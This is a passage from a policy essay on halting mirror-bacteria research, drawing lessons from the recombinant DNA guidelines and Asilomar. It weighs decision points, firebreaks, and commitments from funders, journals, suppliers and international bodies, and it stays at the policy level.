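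The NIH still took 18 months after Falmouth to change the guidelines, and in that time it published two sets of proposals and held a public hearing. It also gave outsiders more say. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), explains that the national committee grew from 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Every local safety committee needed two members from outside the institution.

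After 1978 anyone could propose changes to the guidelines, and the NIH revised them about every three months. This let the rules keep up with the evidence, but it also gave researchers regular opportunities to ask for exemptions. The committee member who objected in 1979 thought each exemption would bring pressure to exempt riskier work.

### Data, familiarity or money?

Falmouth best explains why specialists changed their minds about K-12. Familiarity also mattered, partly as evidence. By 1983, Talbot writes, thousands of laboratories had made millions of copies of recombinant DNA without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. If ordinary experiments had often produced dangerous germs, laboratory workers would probably have fallen ill. But this record could not rule out a rare harm, or a cancer that takes decades to appear. It also provided no evidence about the experiments that the rules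 had prevented.

Recombinant DNA attracted commercial interest from the start. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Doogab Yi describes how an experiment that copied animal genes in bacteria helped prompt the 1974 letter. A member of Berg's committee told a *New York Times* journalist about the experiment. The newspaper's article, published a few weeks before the letter, did not mention any biological hazard.

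A few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks that if the news had come out at the time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

Bacteria were soon making human insulin and growth hormone, and companies asked the NIH to let them grow the bacteria in larger quantities than the guidelines normally allowed. The estimated risk was falling just as the benefits were becoming obvious. Either change was a legitimate reason to loosen the limits, so commercial interest doesn't show that the decision was wrong, though it makes it harder to know how much each reason counted.

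Rivalry between scientists added to the pressure to loosen the limits. Few laboratories could provide the highest levels of containment, so a researcher whose work had a strict rating might have to wait while competitors went ahead. Scientists also wanted to keep Congress from writing the rules, which gave them another reason to emphasise that the danger was small.

The evidence would probably have led to looser rules for K-12 even without these pressures. The pressures may do more to explain why the NIH kept widening the exemptions while some of its own safety questions were still unanswered.

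### What Asilomar left out

On the third day of the 1975 meeting, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists. The group argued that scientists in the field could not wisely regulate this work alone, and it wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Sixteen journalists attended, but only after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

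The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, is evidence against the argument that the public should be left out because the subject was too technical. In 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt their riskier experiments while a citizens' board studied the matter. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules like these helped the Boston area's biotechnology industry to operate.

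Excluding people may have caused a lasting loss of trust. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) accepts that self-regulation can win public acquiescence for a while, but argues that it has eventually produced distrust.

The participants also left out deliberate misuse. Cobb explains that the recent Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with the problem. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the treaty came into force a month after the meeting. But the Soviet Union had already begun a secret weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Containment rules can reduce accidents but offer little protection against a government that wants to make a weapon.

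The organisers of the 2025 anniversary meeting tried to correct both omissions by making biological weapons and public involvement two of its five themes. They invited social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and researchers from China and the Global South, whereas nearly everyone at the 1975 meeting had been a white man from a rich country or the Soviet bloc. Participants published entreaties condemning biological weapons and calling for more democratic control of biotechnology, in addition to the one on mirror life.

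GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that 49 organisations and 41 individuals disputed the democratic legitimacy of anything the 2025 meeting might conclude. Cobb, who attended, noticed gaps in the discussion. For example, nobody debated gain-of-function research, although the organisers had suggested it. The group was larger and more varied than in 1975 and found it harder to decide anything. The 1975 participants had a single problem and could settle it with a vote, but those in 2025 could not agree on a joint position on any theme.

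### How mirror bacteria differ

The technique already worked in 1974. Bacteria were copying toad genes, and several groups were planning more experiments, so the pause held back scientists who could have gone ahead at once. Their compliance had to last only a few months, but it is more impressive than the decision to give up a mirror cell that nobody could build. Because the technique worked, many scientists also wanted the limits lifted and had a reason to produce evidence of safety. Hardly anyone now has a similar reason to produce evidence that mirror bacteria are safe.

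Biologists could also test recombinant DNA in small steps, starting with harmless combinations and trying slightly riskier ones after seeing the results. Talbot explains that a typical experiment added less than one part in a thousand to a bacterium's DNA. Mirror bacteria cannot be tested this way, because almost everything that makes them worrying would already be present in the first living cell.

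In 1975 most participants thought they could contain a mistake. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist and one of the organisers, had warned that accidents in this field would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious". He proposed using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Even if such bacteria survived, they would face the viruses, predators and immune defences that mirror bacteria might escape.

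Finally, specialists from other fields lowered the risk estimate for recombinant DNA but raised it for mirror bacteria. Experts on infectious disease concluded that the molecular biologists had worried too much about K-12, while many of the immunologists and ecologists who examined mirror bacteria doubted the danger at first and ended up more worried. The fall in the estimate for recombinant DNA is therefore a poor reason to expect the same for mirror bacteria.

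## Where can a line be drawn when the earlier steps are useful?

Biologists cannot start with a small, safe version of a mirror bacterium, as they could with recombinant DNA. The research that leads towards one still proceeds in steps, and most of the steps are worth taking for other reasons. Almost everyone in the debate thinks nobody should make the organism, but they disagree about how much of the earlier research should also stop.

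### Who would pay for a wide ban?

The best-known benefits are medical. Researchers are developing drugs from short mirror-image strands of genetic material, and several have reached clinical trials. David Gillum, Arthur Daemmrich and Kathleen Vogel list three in a commentary published by the University of Kent: one for anaemia, one for leukaemia and a type of brain cancer, and one for inflammatory and metabolic disorders. *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* adds that mirror glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary sugar but has no calories, and that mirror DNA might store data for longer than natural DNA.

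A ban on everything that might help someone build a mirror cell would also stop work that involves no mirror molecules. DeMarco reported that John Glass said at a 2025 conference that advances toward a mirror cell would also help biologists build synthetic cells of ordinary handedness, and that he regarded them as good for people. Evans and colleagues point out that if the idea of precursor knowledge is taken to an absurd extreme, all biochemistry produces it.

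The difficulty extends to messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which are already in wide use. They carry genetic instructions that the body would normally destroy quickly, so chemists alter the molecule to make it last longer and to make the immune system less likely to detect it. Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, place these vaccines at one end of a five-stage scale and mirror life at the other. They think current mRNA medicines are vastly less risky than mirror life, since they break down and cannot copy themselves. But a rule that restricted genetic material just for being durable and hard to detect could affect vaccines as well as mirror cells.

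A wide ban would protect everyone, but the losses would fall on chemists, cell-builders and drug companies, and on patients, most of whom would never learn which treatment they had missed. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that opinion is similarly divided. People who work on biosecurity tend to favour more caution, while people in medicine and biotechnology worry about losing important innovations.

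Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) quotes Katarzyna Adamala as saying that mirror biology has no benefit "that couldn't be achieved other ways with normal biology". This is plausible for mirror organisms, which she was arguing against, but much harder to believe for mirror molecules, because their resistance to the body's enzymes comes from their reversed handedness. The *Science* article she co-wrote also calls for research on mirror molecules to continue.

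### Zhu's case against early limits

Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, is trying to make one of the components that other scientists want to restrict. He argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science", and that a broad halt would therefore give up real benefits now to prevent something nobody can do. He expects the component he is working on to greatly speed up drug discovery. *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* reports that he likens a halt now to banning alternating current before electrification, or banning gene cloning before anyone had used it to make insulin.

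Zhu warns that mirror molecules, which most people in the debate treat as the safe category, might prove toxic or become so useful that they end up as pollutants. He wants scientists to deal with such risks through open discussion and analysis as the work goes on. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, similarly says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that the risks are worth considering but that "we should not restrict research too early".

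The history of gene cloning only partly supports Zhu. Despite the 1974 pause and the strict rules that followed, bacteria were making insulin within a few years. The case counts against a long, broad ban, but it also suggests that a short, narrow pause need not delay useful work much. The comparison with alternating current is weaker, because an electrical accident does not multiply as bacteria do.

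Zhu's point about distance can support either waiting or acting early. If a mirror organism is decades away, restricting its components is less urgent, but limits are also easiest to agree on before anyone's business depends on the work. Adam Day, of the United Nations University, told a Geneva audience that regulators often give technologies serious attention only after markets have come to rely on them, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, often hears that it is too early to act on mirror life. She told Ireland that people should decide which signs would show that it is no longer too early, and who is responsible for watching for them.

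### Decision points

Evans and colleagues want a ban on mirror bacteria but think the 2024 warning should have made clear which earlier research may continue. Readers could take it to permit all research until making a mirror bacterium is almost trivial, or to forbid any work that might someday help make one.

They picture research as a slope, with basic biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. A decision point is a barrier that people place on the slope in advance, and research may go ahead only above it. When scientists reach the barrier, they stop and weigh the risks and benefits again with the public, given what they have learned. Together they can then keep the barrier where it is or move it to the next suitable place.

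The idea comes partly from a 2016 National Academies committee on gene drives. The committee proposed testing modified mosquitoes in containment, then in the field, and then monitoring them after release, with a reassessment and a chance to stop at each stage.

A barrier works only if people can tell which side of it they are on and have a good reason to stop there. Evans and colleagues give two examples of weak barriers. In the first, a National Academies report accepted human gene editing for "serious" diseases. Sickle cell disease clearly qualifies, but people will disagree about deafness or extreme shortness, and each approval could make the next, slightly less serious case look reasonable. The second is a rule for embryos that combine human and animal cells, based on the animal's intelligence. Such a rule would have to divide a continuous scale, and nobody could justify stopping at rats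 rather than at pigs.

Evans and colleagues' model of a strong barrier is the line between editing the body cells of a living person and making changes that the person's descendants would inherit. Most people can understand the distinction, and most European countries have put it into law. Evans and colleagues say that the line has held for 50 years, but it has been breached at least once, notoriously, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui implanted gene-edited embryos in women. The norm survived, and the direct harm was confined to a few people. If someone crossed a line drawn close to the creation of mirror life, the harm might spread without being confined to any group.

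Evans and colleagues suggest five possible lines for mirror-life research without insisting on any of them. The earlier ones concern making parts of cells, and the later ones whether a cell can reproduce. The first would also hold back research on ordinary biology, while the last would allow a mirror bacterium that could live only under tightly controlled conditions. They object to an even more permissive line, which would allow a fully capable mirror bacterium as long as nobody released it, because little would stop a rogue or careless person from crossing it. They suggest that one class of mirror component could be off limits for now, partly because it would be obvious if somebody had made one.

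One of the later options would allow a mirror cell as long as it could not multiply. This line is easy to state, and the public already regards self-replicating things as dangerous. But Evans and colleagues find it hard to imagine why scientists would do all the work needed to reach it if they then had to stop. Those who did would probably want to go further. Even a clear line is more likely to hold if the research leading up to it is worth doing for its own sake.

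### Evidence gates

Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel propose a similar scheme but pay more attention to the people who would have to run it. Their commentary, which follows a workshop they organised in Washington in October 2025, sorts research into three groups. Work on mirror molecules could continue under existing safety rules. Attempts to build a self-replicating mirror organism should face intense scrutiny or a ban, at least for now. Components and partial systems fall into a "yellow zone" between these, where each evidence gate would trigger a review before work continued.

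The participants agreed more about governance in general than about any particular rule. In a poll, 80% said governments should already be considering regulation and 6% disagreed. But only 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed explicitly at creating mirror organisms at this stage, 31% opposed a prohibition and the rest were unsure. Yet the organisers listed as a point of consensus that efforts to create such organisms should not proceed. Some participants may have thought the work unwise without wanting a formal ban, or the discussion may have changed their minds after the poll.

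Gillum and his co-authors also describe how a national rule could go wrong in a laboratory. It might require containment "appropriate to the level of risk", which gives a university safety officer little help with a mirror molecule that fits none of the usual categories. These officers often have small budgets and little training in the subject. The same component might therefore pass at one university and fail at another, even under a carefully drafted rule.

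An evidence gate also sets only the timing of a review. Somebody still has to decide beforehand what evidence would allow the work to proceed and what would keep it on hold. Otherwise the reviewers will face researchers who have just succeeded, have staff to pay and can explain exactly what they would do next. Regular revisions of the recombinant DNA rules gave researchers regular chances to ask for exemptions, and the same could happen with mirror biology.

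Lean and colleagues raise a different problem with single milestones: risk can build up through many small improvements, none alarming enough to trigger a review. They would watch whole research programmes for three properties: how long the material lasts, how well it escapes detection and whether it can copy itself. Reviews would follow as these advanced. This could catch a gradual build-up that a list of forbidden components would miss. But the first two properties are matters of degree, so a limit on them would have the same weakness as a limit based on animal intelligence. Self-replication is a much sharper boundary, but research reaches it late.

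### Why a RAND scientist wants a firebreak

All these schemes rely on researchers to stop when the rules require it. In a reply to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, a senior physical scientist at the RAND Corporation praises their procedure as a way for legitimate researchers to argue about what to permit, but says Evans and colleagues pay too little attention to people who would make a mirror organism in order to release it.

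People who want to cause harm cannot currently do the long and expensive foundational research by themselves. But legitimate laboratories might do much of it for good reasons, obey every rule and publish the results. Someone who wanted to cause harm could then ignore the limit on permitted research and finish the work. "The way to stop them is to not do their work for them," the RAND scientist writes. The gap between permitted research and a mirror organism must therefore be wide enough that anyone willing to break the rules would find it practically impossible to do the rest. The scientist calls this gap a firebreak and accepts that it might sacrifice valuable research and look excessive compared with precautions against other hazards.

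Evans and colleagues objected to the lowest line for fear of a rogue actor, but they judged the higher lines mainly by whether a barrier was clear and what useful research it would stop. A firebreak should be judged above all by how far a rule-breaker could get with everything the rules had allowed others to publish.

There is a disputed component that Fady would prefer nobody made, but he told Ireland that he could accept its use in manufacturing if nobody ever took the next step towards a living cell. That condition could bind the laboratory that made the component, but not a stranger who read how the laboratory made it.

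Sebastian Oehm signed the 2024 warning and also helped to found a company that explores mirror proteins, so a line drawn well before mirror bacteria could go against his own interests. He nevertheless told BBC Science Focus that the history of regulation is a reason not to draw a line "just before the final bad outcome", because even a slight breach would leave the world at risk. He wants a line that allows most of the useful work but is still well short of a mirror bacterium.

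It is hard to decide how wide the firebreak should be. The usual forecasts of 10 to 30 years help little, because many of them assume large investments or an international consortium. A small group working in secret would probably take much longer than that. A government with a hidden programme could cross a far wider gap than such a group could, so a firebreak would offer less protection against it.

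The gap can also shrink without anyone crossing a line. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that a wider range of people might attempt it, according to BBC Science Focus. A line drawn far enough from mirror life in 2026 might be too close ten years later, because better tools would have made the remaining work easier.

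Decision points allow people to move the line to a later step when the evidence is reassuring. If they later learn that this was a mistake, moving the line back would be difficult, because the research done in between will already be public and nobody can withdraw it. This is a strong reason to start with the line at an early step and to demand better evidence for moving it to a later one than for leaving it in place. On this basis, the two proposals fit together reasonably well. The need for a firebreak would determine how far the line could ever move, and decision points would govern the research before that limit.

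Not everyone wants such a wide margin. Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, a Geneva science and diplomacy organisation, argued at the 2026 meeting for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks meant to anticipate every danger. Narrow lines are easier to agree on and block less research. But the RAND scientist most fears a narrow line around the organism itself that permits everything else.

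### What scientists agreed in Manchester and Washington

Two meetings discussed these questions in September 2025. The first was a conference in Manchester, *Engineering & Safeguarding Synthetic Life* (2025). Its organisers invited scientists, engineers, ethicists and policymakers, and anyone could register. Smithsonian magazine reports that participants debated the risks and benefits of creating mirror life, and quotes Glass as saying "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad.

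The Manchester Institute of Biotechnology also reported on a workshop where experts discussed how to govern the technologies that might lead to a mirror organism. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which sponsored a meeting at the university, exists to reduce the danger from mirror life. Yet one clear lesson for the fund's James Smith was the importance of protecting the possible benefits of mirror drugs.

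Smith was speaking at the second event, a two-day workshop in Washington that his organisation had asked the US National Academies to hold. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion and stresses that its lists give the views of individual speakers, not a consensus. Several speakers saw large benefits and few risks in mirror molecules. Smith called for unambiguous technical milestones at which research would pause while people weighed the evidence. Another speaker thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk.

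In 2024 Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage", and he was unconvinced by such an early alarm. At the later workshop he still suggested that a particular mirror component might be a red line, because it might open a route to self-replication. He may not have changed his mind about how dangerous the bacteria would be. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on where research should pause, so a line is easier to negotiate than a shared estimate of the risk.

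The workshop did not settle how easily someone could get from that component to a self-replicating organism. Joel Schneider, another speaker, thought that major technical obstacles might remain between the two. If he is right, permitting the component would help a rule-breaker less, and the case for restricting it would be weaker. Other speakers wanted more precise terms and a research programme to narrow experts' disagreement about the risk.

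Alta Charo, a law professor who helped lead a National Academies study of human gene editing, gave the workshop several examples of badly drawn lines. Some early bans on human cloning in the 1990s didn't define cloning properly, so they also covered laboratory work that had nothing to do with producing a baby. Bans on research with fetal tissue in the 1970s often covered embryos too, because legislators had defined a fetus as starting with a fertilised egg. She also criticised a 2015 call to hold off on heritable gene editing until there was a "societal consensus". Nobody had defined that consensus, so in her view the supposed pause was really a prohibition. A decision point has the same problem if nobody defines the criteria for passing it.

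At the same workshop, Michael Imperiale presented his questions for weighing the benefits of risky experiments. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that the questions were not enough if an experiment credibly risked ending multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify that risk, and said he had meant the questions to cover the whole range of mirror research, including molecules. Neither would apply the same test to a drug molecule and a living organism, but the cases in between remain hard to judge because nobody knows how much a given component adds to the risk.

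### When does one step lead to the next?

People use "slippery slope" for two different effects, and an example with invented numbers can show the difference. Suppose three steps remain before someone can make a mirror bacterium. Once the previous step is complete, there is a 50% chance that somebody will take the next one within the period that matters. The chance that all three steps are completed is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

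If legitimate researchers complete the first step, the chance rises to 25% because only two steps remain, even though nobody's attitude has changed. But suppose that completing the first step also attracts companies and people who build careers on the work, and this raises the chance of the second step to 80%. The total chance is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This is a slippery slope in the stricter sense that taking one step has made people more likely to take another.

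A strong barrier can have the opposite effect. If researchers complete the first step but a firm rule cuts the chance of the second to 10%, the overall chance falls to 5%, less than half the original figure. So permitting a useful step and firmly barring the next could be safer than a vague disapproval of the whole field that leaves every step at 50%.

This argument for decision points works only if allowing the first step helps make the barrier firm. If the barrier would be just as firm anyway, leaving the first step at 50% too would lower the total to 2.5%. Allowing it might help, because researchers who can pursue useful work have less reason to resent or evade a rule, but nobody has shown this for mirror biology. The RAND scientist could also reply that the 10% applies only to people who respect the barrier. Anyone who ignored it would still benefit from the completed first step.

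Evans and colleagues expect more pressure to take another step once scientists or businesses have invested in going further. A vague rule adds to this pressure, because each exception becomes an argument for the next. Technical progress can also add to it by making the next experiment cheap enough to try out of curiosity.

Sometimes practical obstacles stop a slippery slope without enforcement. Charo described fears in the 1990s that parents would use genetic tests on embryos mainly to choose trivial traits. The tests require in vitro fertilisation, which she called "expensive and unpleasant", and this did much to limit such use. She advised looking for these natural "speed bumps" before building an enforcement system. Mirror cells face some too. Henry Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford Law School, told the conference that DeMarco covered that research is easier to slow or stop when it is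 expensive and unlikely to pay off commercially.

But obstacles like these deter people seeking profit or convenience much more than people who want to cause harm, and they weaken as costs fall. In vitro fertilisation has stayed unpleasant for thirty years, but the tools of biology keep getting cheaper.

A better reason to think mirror-life research can stop short of bacteria is that, as Oehm points out, mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. A chemist who wants a longer-lasting drug doesn't need an organism. Demand for the research should therefore weaken as it gets closer to bacteria, unless an intermediate component turns out to be so useful that an industry grows up around it. Zhu expects a component of this kind to transform drug discovery. If he is right, restricting it would mean giving up more benefits, but permitting it would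 also give more people a stake in the next step.

Oehm told BBC Science Focus that ordinary research is already eroding some of the possible lines. He says this may be fine, since people might decide they do not need those lines, but he wants them to discuss it before the work is done. A firebreak depends on that early discussion, because once someone has published the research that separates a wide gap from a narrow one, people can no longer choose the wide gap.

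## What keeps a halt in place after scientists declare it?

The 38 signatories of the 2024 warning had no authority over anyone else's laboratory, and two years later the halt still depends almost entirely on people choosing to respect it.

As of December 2026, no country appears to have passed a binding rule against creating mirror life, or even to have a bill for one before its legislature. In July, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues were still urging American officials to start work on laws and treaties because both take so long (*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, 2026). An August abstract from the RAND Corporation, reproduced in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), says the field's "most pressing deficit" is the gap between recognising the problem and making a concerted effort to govern it. In November, Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*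 (2026) explained the basics to officials who might come across the idea in a briefing. General laws on laboratory safety and biological weapons still apply, but they were not written with mirror organisms in mind.

### The opinion of colleagues

For now, the strongest restraint is probably the disapproval of other scientists. Katarzyna Adamala says that virtually everyone in the small community that was interested in making mirror cells has agreed not to, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Disapproval matters in such a small field because the same colleagues review a scientist's grant applications, referee the papers and advise students where to work. Building a mirror cell would also take people from several specialties. A project leader would have to persuade each of them to join something their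 peers consider reckless, and any of them could refuse or tell somebody.

Peer pressure works less well on people who disagree with their peers. Kalra and colleagues think someone might go ahead because they reject the scientific concerns, believe they can control the risks, or imagine mirror life would make a controllable weapon. A scientist who considers the danger exaggerated might even expect to be admired for building the first mirror cell. Someone who wants a weapon has little reason to care what synthetic biologists think.

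The warning's organisers never approached most biologists, so a missing signature is weak evidence that someone intends to build a mirror organism. Well-known doubters such as Ting Zhu and Andrew Ellington are not known to be trying to build one. Their dissent matters more for mirror components, because a researcher who makes a disputed component can expect some respected colleagues to approve.

### Funders who refuse

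Funders can stop a project before it starts by refusing to pay for it, without anyone having to catch a rule-breaker. This approach suits mirror bacteria because no ordinary laboratory could afford the work without outside funding. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) want public and private funders to commit to not paying for research whose goal is to create mirror life.

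Some funders already refuse to support the creation of mirror organisms. One is the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity that supports science, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. Its refusal matters because it was a plausible source of money. The foundation's description of its Matter-to-Life programme, written before the warning, gave priority to research that federal agencies did not already support well, and its sample questions included "Can we build a live synthetic cell?"

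Renaissance Philanthropy, another American organisation, announced in November 2025 that it would not fund research "towards" mirror organisms. Ireland reports that several American funders have either ruled out work aimed at mirror life or made clear that the synthetic biology they pay for should avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, took a much weaker step than refusing funding in October 2025, when it added mirror biology to the topics in its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk".

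A lasting commitment from a large public agency not to fund the research would close off far more money than one from a private foundation such as Sloan. Particle News contrasts Sloan with the US National Science Foundation, which awarded grants to the University of California, San Diego and to Yale in 2019, but this is misleading because those grants came before the warning.

The wording of these refusals also affects which research they cover. A funder that rules out research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria has to judge the applicant's purpose. The 2019 applicants stated theirs openly, but scientists could now sincerely propose work on the same components to develop longer-lasting drugs. An instruction to avoid enabling mirror life covers more of this work, but the funder then needs experts to judge which components would make mirror bacteria easier to create, and the experts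 disagree.

Cuéllar and colleagues warn that researchers could find a different funder unless as many funders as possible, especially the largest, commit not to fund the work. If 19 out of 20 refuse, the project can still go ahead with money from the twentieth. A rich individual can decide without a review panel, and a company may fund a component because it expects to sell it. If costs fall, a project that now needs a national agency might one day need only a wealthy enthusiast. A foundation can also drop such a commitment when its leadership changes.

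NTI's *Risky Business* proposes restricting money for high-risk mirror research through the Bio Funders Compact and the Bio Funders Forum, which exist for early conversations about the safety of new biological research. Funders could then share expertise and would be less likely to accidentally undercut each other. Donors outside these groups could still fund the research.

### Journals, suppliers and professional societies

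Scientists build careers on published work, so they have less reason to produce a result that journals won't print. But the refusal comes after the experiment, and authors can still post the paper online. Editors may have more influence over earlier research, where a published method could help someone else take the next step. WHO's guidance framework for the life sciences covers responsible publication, research review and funding. It is voluntary and general, so an editor with a paper on a mirror component would still have to decide at what point such work becomes dangerous.

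Suppliers of specialised materials receive orders long before the research produces results. JCVI recommends more oversight of raw materials and of the technologies that could lead to mirror bacteria, and George Church also favours tracking purchases. The NTI proposals include a government-led effort, with help from publishers and suppliers, to use AI to spot worrying trends in early research. These recommendations don't oblige suppliers to do anything. Chemists who make mirror drugs also buy many of the same materials, and a supplier that questions its customers closely may lose them to a less strict competitor.

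A professional society can write a prohibition into its code of conduct, keep the work out of its meetings and expel members who ignore it. Several scientific organisations have issued statements about mirror life, but in February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had put a moratorium in place. His centre's suggested wording covers only research that leads directly to mirror life, and he considers it "completely uncontroversial as a starting point". The word "directly" probably makes the wording acceptable to so many people, because it leaves the argument about components for later.

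Cuéllar and colleagues report that in 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, an official expert body, independently examined the signatories' analysis and supported its main findings. Such a check may be more useful than another declaration because it can persuade people who distrust a list of names.

### Advice from international bodies

In June 2025 scientists and ethicists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risks of mirror bacteria. Slashdot reported nearly 100 attendees and Particle News more than 150. According to the institute, many of them felt that self-regulation was not enough. Researchers often resist outside rules, so this opinion carries more weight coming from them than it would from regulators, although people who attend a meeting about a danger are more likely to be worried about it.

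Ireland reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Such a moratorium would not require proof of harm, and it would cover people who never signed an appeal or made a pledge. But the committee can only advise, so governments have no duty to follow its recommendation.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on mirror life on 9 March 2026. According to the United Nations University, the board considers the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It wants countries to act together well before anyone can make such an organism, for example through a dedicated global forum that would define red lines and strengthen safety and monitoring. A forum could also decide when evidence of safety has become convincing, a task the 2025 Asilomar entreaty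 assigns to nobody. The board, which advises the Secretary-General, cannot create a forum itself, so governments would have to set it up and agree to listen to it.

Researchers at RAND have also discussed banning mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that forbids states to develop germs as weapons. The treaty arguably already prohibits a state from making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but it probably does not prohibit a scientist from making them out of curiosity. It also has no inspectors to check why the bacteria were being made.

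### The fund behind many of the meetings

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that several signatories helped to found, has been involved in much of this activity. It has no regulatory power and mainly organises and funds discussion. It requested and sponsored the National Academies workshop in Washington. It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which aims to recommend possible guardrails and actions for governments and scientific institutions. The Fund and Carnegie also planned a summit in Singapore for September 2026. In Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a donor to the Fund called the summit the leading near-term opportunity to build agreement on prohibiting one disputed mirror component.

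Coefficient Giving also supports the Fund, as does the Sloan Foundation. Sloan's 2024 grant was for "scientist-led dialogues on the potential threat from mirror bacteria". The grant record, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, names James Wagstaff, the structural biologist who had gone with David Relman to warn John Glass earlier that year.

An organisation like this helps a halt to last. After signing a declaration, most scientists go back to their laboratories, and somebody has to keep inviting critics, arranging meetings and talking to officials. Nobody had that job after the 1992 letter. But the halt now relies heavily on one small organisation and its donors, and the meetings would probably become rarer if those donors lost interest.

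The Fund's wide involvement also makes it harder to tell how much independent support the halt has. A workshop, a policy group and a summit might look like three separate signs of concern, even though the same organisation helped to arrange all of them. GESDA reports that participants in the Geneva debate raised a related worry by asking whose worldview was setting the agenda when philanthropies connected with longtermism had backed much of the recent work on the risks.

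Carnegie chose four co-chairs with other backgrounds: Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration; Wilmot James, a former South African member of parliament; Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council; and Chenli Liu, who runs a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. Leptin's and Liu's institutions could help enforce a halt through the research they support. But all four serve as individuals, so their agreement would not bind a European funder or the Chinese government.

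### Countries and generations outside the discussion

The 38 signatories worked in Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. That is a good spread for a scientific paper, but it leaves out most countries. WHO notes that mirror bacteria could disproportionately harm low- and middle-income countries. These countries therefore have a strong interest in the rules, but they have had little part in discussing them.

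At the Geneva debate, someone asked how other countries could hold the decision-makers to account if only twelve countries could afford the research and they set the red lines among themselves. Gérard Escher and Adam Day pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and to CERN, the shared physics laboratory near Geneva. They argued that countries had kept cooperating in both cases because the benefits were broad. The benefits of a halt on mirror bacteria are harder to see, because if it works nobody will notice any difference. Access to mirror medicines might give poorer countries a more tangible reason to support it.

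Kalra and colleagues focus on China in their advice to the United States. They want American officials and scientists to assess the risks jointly with the other major scientific powers, because they fear that a halt agreed only among allies would provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They also think the United States should clearly commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so.

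That advice would be odd for most weapons. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage, which is one reason diplomacy could limit their spread but not stop it. A mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as well as its enemies, so having one would be of little use in responding to a rival's. Rumours of an American programme, however, might persuade other governments that they needed one too.

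People who join the field later may be harder to reach than people in other countries. If 5% of a field's researchers leave each year, only about 36% of those there now will remain after 20 years. Their successors will have better tools, and many may know the 2024 warning only as something that worried an older generation. People already saw the 1992 letter that way by the time of the 2019 grants.

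Collecting more signatures now would do little about this. The warning has to reach newcomers through things they cannot avoid, such as safety training, grant conditions and the law. Newcomers also need to know the reasons for the warning so they can check whether those reasons still hold.

### Is it too early for a law?

In a *Financial Times* article that Particle News summarises, Glass called for laws against creating mirror organisms. A law would apply to people who had never signed anything and would stay in force after the signatories retired. It could also let officials demand records and punish breaches. Cuéllar and colleagues see funders' commitments as a first step and conclude that governments will eventually have to make new policies as well.

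Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials start out thinking self-regulation may be enough. RAND then takes them through possible futures, such as one in which synthetic biology tools have spread throughout society and one in which political tension leads a country to develop a new biological weapon. Afterwards, she said, many felt that existing rules and institutions would not be sufficient. RAND designed the scenarios to strain those rules, so this reaction is only modest evidence that the rules would fail in practice. But it does suggest that people's confidence in self-regulation comes partly from not having considered who might ignore it.

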